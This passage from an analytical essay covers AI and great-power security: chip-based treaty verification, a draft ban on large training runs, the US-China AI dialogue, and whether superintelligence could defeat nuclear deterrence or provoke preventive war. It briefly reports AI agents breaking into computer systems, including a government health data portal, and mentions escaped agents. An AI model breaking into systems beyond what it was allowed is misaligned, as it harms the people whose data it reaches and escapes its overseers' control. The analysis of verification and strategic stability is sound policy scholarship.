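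A cartel might work well for drones or targeting systems. It would do less to stop anyone gaining a decisive advantage, because a superintelligence labelled civilian could still design weapons, and its owner could remove the label in an emergency. The members would also have to include the rivals who most want to get ahead of each other. Another objection comes from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, which argues that governments cannot count and cap AI as they would missiles, because it is a general-purpose tool, and that China stands to gain from any agreement that slows the others while it catches up.

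James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, thinks the great powers share a stronger interest in keeping AI from helping small groups make biological weapons. He compares this to the American and Soviet interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects monitoring to be much harder, because scientists use the same tools for medicine and would lose a great deal if governments restricted them.

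### Watching the chips

Researchers who work on verification hope to get round this problem by watching hardware. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Yonadav Shavit set out a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments keep a record of advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.
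2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents.
3. The developer keeps records of its training runs.
4. Inspectors choose some chips at random, and the developer shows that its records produce the stored fingerprints.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for forbidden training, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), whether the developer owned ten thousand chips or a million. If the developer reran its records on a sealed machine that both sides trusted, inspectors could learn whether it had kept the rules without seeing the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lowers the amount of inspection needed to catch cheating.

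*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Some use features built into chips or separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the layers failed independently, the six together would miss fewer than 2 per cent of violations.

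Chips that a state bought before the tracking began, or made in a hidden factory, would escape the random checks. Today's chips also lack many of the features that the methods need. Hendrycks and Khoja call the methods early but promising, and argue that governments will not hurry to build such systems unless forced to. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to force them. Abecassis also wants to define what is forbidden in terms of chip factories and large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than a model's abilities.

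### A treaty on paper

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervised those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

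The limit on unregistered chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need about a month. Anyone trying to break the training limit quickly would therefore have to hide far more chips than the treaty allows to go unregistered.

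The limit is severe. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the maximum. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train another on that scale. Better training methods would weaken the limit over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after three years a permitted run could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today.

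Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to check, since a few people can develop an idea with little equipment. The draft treaty would let members take protective measures against a violator, with force as a last resort. So the agreement also rests on a threat, but members would act on a shared rule and an inspection rather than on one government's guess about another. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

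### Pressing a rival to accept a better deal

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), an essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler argues that a state can use strategic pressure to overcome obstacles to a deal that benefits both sides, rather than to extract concessions. Two weeks earlier, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argued that uncertainty about AI gives rivals a shared interest in stability, and again called for ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. He also suggests that an initial competition in offensive weapons might build the industry needed for a later switch to defensive ones.

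Pressure could lead a wary government to accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the government rates the present standoff at 2, an honest agreement on defence at 3, and an agreement on which the other side cheats at 0. If it sees an even chance of cheating, it values the offer at 1.5 and turns it down. If its rival then makes clear that refusal will lead to an arms race worth only 1, accepting becomes the better choice, without anyone having to give up anything in the final agreement.

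The pressure works only if the governments have some minimum of trust in each other. In this example, a government that sees less than a one-in-three chance that the other is honest will still refuse the deal, and an arms race follows. Verification could raise that chance. But a state strong enough to make the threat convincing also has the most difficulty making its own promises credible, and the deal still depends on Drexler's claim that defence can be made stable.

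### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official diplomacy has started with a much smaller step. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China calls it the AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it.

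The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next exchange for November at the latest. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the governments would likely use it if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. The attack on Hugging Face was one such case, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security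 Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations would allow, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

Coe and Vaynman's account helps explain why the governments began with a warning channel. A warning about an escaped agent reveals little that would help an enemy plan an attack, and neither side has to open a laboratory or slow its work. The channel could prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, but it would not reassure a government that fears its rival's work will succeed as intended.

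The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the latest account on record in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". His reported remarks leave unclear whether the November exchange had already taken place, and they mention no inspections or limits on what either country may build.

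## Could any state gain a decisive weapon?

The absence of agreed limits matters more if a state could build a weapon that defeats a nuclear power. Such a weapon would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly all the warheads they launched. Disrupting the enemy's chain of command might delay retaliation but would leave the weapons intact.

Stopping nearly all of an enemy's warheads may not be enough. If a country launches 500 warheads and the defence stops 98 per cent of them, ten get through. At the average direct death toll per weapon in Xia and colleagues' larger South Asian war, those ten would kill more than three million people. Even a defence with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 61 per cent chance of stopping all 500 (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). An attacker could also combine a surprise strike with a defence.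 If the strike destroyed 90 per cent of the 500 warheads and the defence stopped 90 per cent of the remaining 50, five would land.

Optimists about deterrence think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough, according to a chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defence institute NIDS. But a reckless leader might accept more risk than these optimists expect.

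### Fearon's case that deterrence will hold

James Fearon gives the fullest argument that AGI will not produce a decisive weapon in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, and gives five main reasons:

1. Nobody can test the plan. A disarming strike needs thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work together the first time, and no government can rehearse it against the real target. Simulations rest on assumptions that may be wrong, so even a brilliant planner could not give a reliable chance of success.
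2. Decoys multiply the targets. Fearon draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining data from many sensors to pick out the real weapons may be too hard for any computer.
3. Commanders can move their forces at random. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the choice from information it does not have.
4. Governments can isolate their systems. They can keep nuclear networks off the internet, use printed code tables, and program missiles before launch so that they need no further instructions.
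5. Missiles are not the only means of delivery. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or hide weapons on the seabed.

These countermeasures are also dangerous. A missile that nobody can recall makes accidents worse, and hidden bombs in foreign cities would alarm any government that learned of them. Geist's argument is not conclusive either, because problems that are too hard to solve exactly often have good approximate solutions, though an approximate solution that missed one submarine would be useless.

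If Fearon is right, a country whose output rose tenfold could buy far more drones than a nuclear-armed rival but still be unable to conquer it. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one.

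Fearon allows that an early lead in AI might help a state seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he worries more about what small groups could do with AI.

### Finding the silos and the trucks

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear forces were losing their protection well before today's AI. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985. Better navigation and guidance have raised that to about 90 per cent.

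If an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and the warheads fail independently, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 accuracy and about two at the modern accuracy. With three warheads per silo at the modern accuracy, there is an 82 per cent chance that none survives, provided that no single fault affects the whole attack and the victim does not fire on warning. The improvement in accuracy makes a country that depends on silos much less secure.

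Mobile launchers are large trucks, and they are harder to hit because they can drive away. In a 2026 interview that he and Nikita Lalwani gave to 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy said that in most unclassified models the attacker uses nuclear warheads to cover the area where a truck might be. If a truck drives at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. If each warhead destroys trucks within a radius r, the attacker needs roughly (vt/r)² warheads. For a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour and a destructive radius of three kilometres, the attacker needs about 11 warheads after ten minutes and 100 after half an hour.

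Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than analysts can study, and AI that could find a truck within minutes would save the attacker most of those warheads. Lalwani and Winter-Levy reply that the defender can cheaply hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, or move the real ones under cloud cover. Doubling the trucks' speed would quadruple the number of warheads the attacker needed.

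Lieber and Press concede that a country can still protect its arsenal if it deploys its weapons well. They expect the strongest countries to manage this and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle. A lead in AI might therefore be decisive against North Korea long before it was decisive against Russia.

### Could the oceans become transparent?

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a large arsenal to destroy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker would need to find all of them at once. If it knew the position of each of ten submarines 95 per cent of the time, and lost track of each one independently of the others, it would know all ten positions only about 60 per cent of the time.

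The Cold War offers some support to both sides. The Hoover Institution notes that the easiest way to track a submarine is to follow it from its home port. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and Lieber and Press report that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy, drawing on research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, agrees that the US Navy tracked them better than most people realise, but denies that the Navy could ever have disarmed the Soviet Union. Some submarines would have been in port, and the land missiles would have remained.

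In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) describes how a country with a large lead in AI might search the whole ocean for submarines. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites would use laser pulses to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

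Submarine specialists mostly disagree. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Eli Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies discussed in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. If he is right, Pimpale's satellites would not find enough submarines for the drones to follow.

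Tom Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that the sensors and drones that threaten submarines can also protect them. Russia and China keep their submarines close to home, where they can lay sensors and mines and send aircraft against intruders. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. He therefore expects protection to improve faster than the threat, and thinks submarines will probably remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

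These forecasts mostly concern known methods at roughly the present pace of research. They are less reassuring if AI compresses 50 years of research into five.

### The price of a shield

There is a similar dispute about scale in missile defence. A defender has less than half an hour to track warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys, and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but could not stop Russia's.

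Pimpale thinks cost is the real obstacle to missile defense and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, the defender gains the advantage. He thinks AI could reduce military costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would allow the leading country to put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit.

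Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies he examines, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI made all of this free, between a third and a half of the cost would remain. To reach a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale expects AI to reduce those too, because they include engineers' salaries and components whose cost comes mainly from design and testing. He may be right, but this part of his forecast is less certain.

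Decoys could undo even a tenfold saving. Suppose each $1 million missile carries 20 decoys at $10,000 each, and the defence cannot tell them from the warhead. The attacker pays $1.2 million, and the defender needs 21 interceptors at $100,000 each, or $2.1 million. Interceptors in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth, so a defence needs many of them. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that countering ten North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors.

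An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that autonomous weapons could attack command centres very quickly, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the hardest danger to assess. But the American command system alone has more than 150 parts, some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, and a virus untested on the real network may fail. British submarines also carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain no longer exists, so an attacker who cut off communications from London would still have to find the submarines.

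### Means that nobody has foreseen

Every argument so far concerns weapons people can already imagine. Hendrycks and colleagues list several in *Superintelligence Strategy*, including a transparent ocean and a "fog of war machine" that would deceive an enemy about what was happening. But they also warn of "unknown unknowns". They regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention, and compare the only country to have it to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Gubrud had similarly argued that molecular machines could weaken nuclear deterrence in several ways at once.

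A state could develop a weapon that no one now foresees, just as people in 1900 could not have foreseen the atomic bomb. But that example doesn't tell us how likely such weapons are. Fearon objects that if AGI may have any power that physics allows, no policy makes sense, including racing to get it first, because citizens could not trust even their own government with it. He suggests starting from what a superintelligence could not do. It could not send a signal faster than light or know the result of a coin toss that it had no means of observing.

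Those limits don't rule out everything Fearon's argument needs them to. Nobody would have to predict where a submarine was going if a new sensor could show where it was. Fearon also admits he has no answer to a machine that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His case is strong for the next decade or so, as long as the technology is recognisable, but beyond that it becomes a matter of judgement.

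Even if a weapon worked, a leader would have to trust it before ordering its use. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If the system were wrong, millions of people could die, and the president could not check its answer without starting the war. The president might still mistakenly believe it, and a rival might fear that he did.

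### Four years with the only bomb

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This period is the closest thing in history to a test of whether a state can gain a decisive weapon. The United States had few of the bombs. According to figures the US government later declassified, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The early bombs needed a team of specialists to assemble them, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

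The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians dispute how much it contributed compared with the Soviet attack on Manchuria. The bomb may also have made Stalin more careful. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 but did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. He may have held back because he feared the bomb or because he wanted to avoid any war with the United States.

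Despite its nuclear monopoly, the United States did not get what it most wanted from the Soviet Union, which rejected the Baruch plan, tightened its control of eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, and built its own bomb.

In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously hinder the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States had also cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and its leaders were unwilling to begin a war that would kill millions of people who had recently been their allies.

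The precedent supports Fearon in one way, since the Soviet Union resisted pressure without any nuclear weapons. But the monopoly failed partly because the United States built bombs slowly. By 1955 it had more than 2,000, and a monopoly with that many might have achieved much more. A country with superintelligence and automated factories might build its arsenal in less than ten years.

### When both sides invest more

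Rivals who see a new weapon usually spend more on countering it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), show that a technology can favour attackers when both sides invest a little and defenders when both invest a lot. One of their examples is the search for software flaws, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to repair.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share p of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws.

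| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | About 1 |

Getting better at searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses most of what the attacker finds, but later it helps the defender, because few flaws remain. If AI becomes good enough at finding flaws and both sides have it, nuclear command networks could end up safer than they are today. If only the attacker has it, and finds 90 per cent of the flaws while the defender finds 10 per cent, the attacker can use 81 per cent of all the flaws.

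In missile defence, by contrast, equal growth can leave the defender worse off. If both sides build ten times as much and the defence still stops 98 per cent of warheads, then 5,000 warheads arrive instead of 500, and 100 get through instead of ten. So whether AI favours attack or defence depends on the weapon, the level of investment and how evenly the technology is spread between rivals.

### How long a lead lasts

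Military leads have often been short, but some have lasted for decades:

| Technology | First country | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (test) | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb (test) | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile (full-range flight) | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 15 months |
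| Missile with several separately aimed warheads (in service) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 5 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft (in service) | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

None of these leads gave its owner a decisive advantage. Stealth aircraft helped the United States defeat Iraq twice but did not make it safe for the United States to attack Russia. The first country to own a new weapon may also fail to see its value. Britain introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for battleships. Christopher Chyba (2020) notes in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* that it was Japan and the United States that used carriers to transform naval war.

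Leads in AI are currently much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, which is in line with ChinaTalk's estimate. In October 2025, it estimated that models anyone can download were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity. These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one that it has not released.

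The importance of a seven-month gap depends on the speed of progress. The gap is short compared with the four years of the atomic monopoly, but if AI made research ten times as fast, it would amount to almost six years of progress at the old speed. It would then matter far more, unless the country behind stole the results.

Theft has shortened leads before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. But Fuchs could not supply the plutonium, so Soviet engineers had to build reactors to make it. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to build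 anything like a reactor, but does need enough chips to run millions of copies.

Even the country that keeps its lead may be slow to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and train their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, and a failed nuclear first strike would be among the most dangerous mistakes a country could make.

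Armies provide evidence for and against this view. Ferguson reports that Ukraine expected to make ten million drones in 2026, while an American plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. So the country that leads the world in AI was far behind in one of AI's main military uses. But Ferguson also says Ukrainian companies now improve their drones within weeks, so an army can adopt technology quickly when its country is fighting for survival. If AI could do most of the design, testing and production, human habits would slow adoption less.

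Slow adoption can also hurt the country under threat. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects the class to serve until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design, the navy could not replace the fleet in time. According to the paper, constant innovation could probably still preserve the ability to retaliate, but it would risk an arms race.

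The leader has a period of advantage only if it can build its weapon before the rival has had time to notice and respond. Suppose a satellite network takes five years to build, and the rival notices after one year and needs three more for countermeasures. The rival is then ready before the network is finished, so the leader has no period of advantage. If AI cuts the building time to one year and the other figures stay the same, the leader has an advantage for three years. Chyba observes that rivals can watch missile-defence tests, whereas a government's advances in AI may stay secret until it uses them, which would make the rival slower to notice.

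### What would settle the dispute

Navies could answer part of the question by hunting their own missile submarines. The crews would use decoys, jamming and random routes, and referees who knew the submarines' positions would check every claimed detection. If a search network located every submarine at once and tracked them all for a year, that would seriously weaken the case that submarines are safe. Pimpale's plan would look much less plausible if detection ranges kept shrinking even as sensors and software improved, as Stefanick thinks has happened with passive sonar.

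A similar trial could test missile defence. An independent team would launch dozens of missiles with decoys it had designed itself, without telling the defenders what to expect. To succeed, the defenders would have to stop the missiles for less than the missiles and decoys cost, because otherwise the attacker could add more. Rivals would see such a test, but they would probably never learn the result of the submarine hunt.

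No trial can rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of. The best available evidence is how long AI-designed hardware takes to go from a new idea to thousands of working units. If that still takes several years, rivals will usually have a chance to respond. If one country can do it in a few months while its rivals still need years, we can no longer rely on Fearon's confidence in countermeasures, even if every submarine is still hidden.

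## Would a rival strike first?

If a country that pulls ahead in AI can build new weapons faster than its rivals can counter them, the rivals have a reason to attack before it has them. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is one of the dangers of an AI race. But an attack would do both sides great harm, and the country in front would presumably give something up to avoid it. Anyone who predicts such a war has to explain why the governments would not make a deal.

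### Why states fight when they could bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked this about wars in general. He set aside cases where leaders are irrational, or where they enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so even selfish leaders should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

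Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a simple model of two states bargaining over territory. For illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1, state A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Both would do better than by fighting under any peaceful division that gives A more than 0.48 but less than 0.68.

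Many familiar accounts of war don't explain why states would miss such a division. Without a world government, nobody stops a state from attacking, but that doesn't make attacking worthwhile. The security dilemma explains why rivals arm and grow afraid, but not why they could not settle. Fearon argues that even the fear of a rising power is not enough, because the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak and could offer concessions to prevent one.

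He finds two explanations convincing. One is that each government knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has a reason to bluff about them. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. If B offers 0.64, even a strong A will accept, and B keeps 0.36. If B offers 0.32, only a weak A will accept. B then has an even chance of keeping 0.68 and an even chance of a war worth 0.16 to it, an average of 0.42. The low offer is better for B on average, though it brings a 50 per cent chance of war. A strong A cannot convince B just by saying that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same.

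AI makes this problem harder because a government often cannot prove its strength without losing some of it. For example, if it shows a rival how it would break into the rival's command network, the rival will fix the vulnerability.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which one side would have a reason to break a good bargain later and the other side knows it. Fearon thinks this is the real cause of preventive war between rational states. He also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, but finds this explanation less convincing, since states can usually take turns or offer something else in exchange. Powell argues that these disputes are commitment problems too.

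Powell thinks scholars have relied too much on missing information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, each side usually knows well what the other can do, yet many such wars go on. In the mid-1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions, hoping to satisfy him. As it learned more, it became surer that no acceptable concession would be enough, and in 1939 it fought. Better information can therefore bring a war closer, which complicates Sarah Kreps's argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that rivals would be safer if they could see more of one another's progress.

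### Fighting over tomorrow's wealth

A small example shows how the commitment problem works. A declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, but only a 0.1 chance of winning one tomorrow. One prize worth 1 is available today and another tomorrow, and the winner of a war today gets both. If war does 0.1 of damage to the state, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

To prevent the declining state from attacking, its rival can give it all of today's prize, worth 1, and promise it a share of tomorrow's. But tomorrow the rival will need to give only as much as the weakened state could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 to the declining state, so it attacks. Both states would have been better off if the rival could have committed to giving another 0.15 tomorrow.

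If war causes a loss of 0.3, attacking is worth only 0.9. The rival can then keep the peace by giving up most of today's prize, without promising anything about the future.

If the cost stays at 0.3 but tomorrow's prize is 10, attacking is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.3 = 6.3. Peace is worth at most 1.7, which is today's prize of 1 plus the 0.7 that the state, by then weaker, could expect from a war tomorrow. So the state attacks, although it would have kept the peace if tomorrow's prize were smaller. The larger prize means it would lose far more by waiting, while the rival can offer no more in advance than before.

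Powell's general result is that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining state for each year's loss out of that year's income. In the example, abundance makes even small shifts dangerous. When today's and tomorrow's prizes are each worth 1 and war costs 0.1, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 40 percentage points. When tomorrow's prize is worth 10, a fall of just over four points is enough.

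Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks and in disputes over things that make their owner stronger. Taiwan could become the subject of such a dispute because of its chip factories. If China gained control of them in a settlement, it could use them to build up its AI and then demand more. The United States might therefore refuse a compromise it would accept over an island without chip factories.

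### When gains matter less, or war destroys them

Drexler's case for peace assumed that extra wealth matters less to people the more they have. On that assumption, the declining state still has a reason to attack, but its rival can buy peace for much less.

Suppose a holding of x is worth log₂(1 + x), so that a prize of 1 is worth 1 but a prize of 10 is worth only about 3.5. When tomorrow's prize is 10, attacking is worth about 2.4 and peace without a binding promise is worth just over 1.0, so the state still attacks. The table shows how much of tomorrow's prize the rival would have to guarantee, in addition to all of today's prize, to prevent the attack. War costs 0.3 in every row.

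| Tomorrow's prize | Share needed if every unit matters equally | Share needed if extra units matter less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 10 | 53% | 16% |
| 100 | 59% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 4% |

If leaders want comfort for their citizens, a rising state could secure peace by promising to give away 4 per cent of a thousandfold gain. It would lose little by keeping that promise, which makes the promise easier to believe. If leaders want power, the state would have to promise more than half of everything, and if it were strong enough to keep it all, it would be tempted to break its word. In either case somebody has to make the promise credible, so the treaty machines that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose would matter a great deal if they worked.

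The destruction a war would cause can keep the peace even without any promise. Suppose war destroys part of both prizes and the attacker also loses 0.3. When tomorrow's prize is 10 and every unit matters equally, attacking stops being worthwhile once war destroys about 80 per cent of what the two sides are fighting over. A full nuclear exchange could easily destroy that much, but a cyberattack on a training run or a successful disarming strike would not.

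Powell adds that the yearly cost of deterrence can lead rivals to prefer war. If a state expects to spend 5 a year for twenty years to hold off a threat, or 100 in total, a war that would remove the threat at an expected cost of 80 looks cheaper. An AI arms race could strengthen this incentive if each new generation of weapons made the last one useless, or weaken it if machines made defence cheap.

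### What governments have done

The United States had a strong reason for preventive war after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, because it still had many more bombs and expected its advantage to shrink. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. Earlier that year its main strategy paper, NSC 68, had rejected a surprise attack, partly because it would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In 1953 President Eisenhower asked again, in a memorandum, whether duty to future generations might require a war at the best available moment. By the following summer he was telling reporters that preventive war was impossible.

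American officials considered the idea again when China was close to a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed little interest. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested a bomb a month later. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. In the example's terms, the expected shift was too small to justify a war. Five years later, after fighting on the border, the Soviet Union hinted that it might bomb China's nuclear sites, but it did not attack.

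In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. They found that governments were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. American officials could find all three conditions in China today, including a past war, in Korea. But China now has nuclear weapons, so cases involving countries without them are a poor guide to what Washington would risk by attacking.

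Israel has been more willing to attack than the United States was in the early Cold War. Its aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 and a Syrian one in September 2007. Neither Iraq nor Syria went to war in response, but Iraq put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later American bombers hit three sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, and the fighting lasted twelve days in all. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, so the first campaign had not removed the fear that led to it.

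None of the countries that Israel and the United States bombed had nuclear weapons, and the attackers could expect to survive any retaliation. When the target was a nuclear power or a very large country, governments debated an attack and then decided against it. There are too few cases to establish a rule, and a government that thought it was about to lose its independence might accept more risk than Truman or Johnson did. Still, the United States let both of its main rivals build the bomb, which is hard to explain if war breaks out whenever power is about to shift.

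### An attack on a rival's AI

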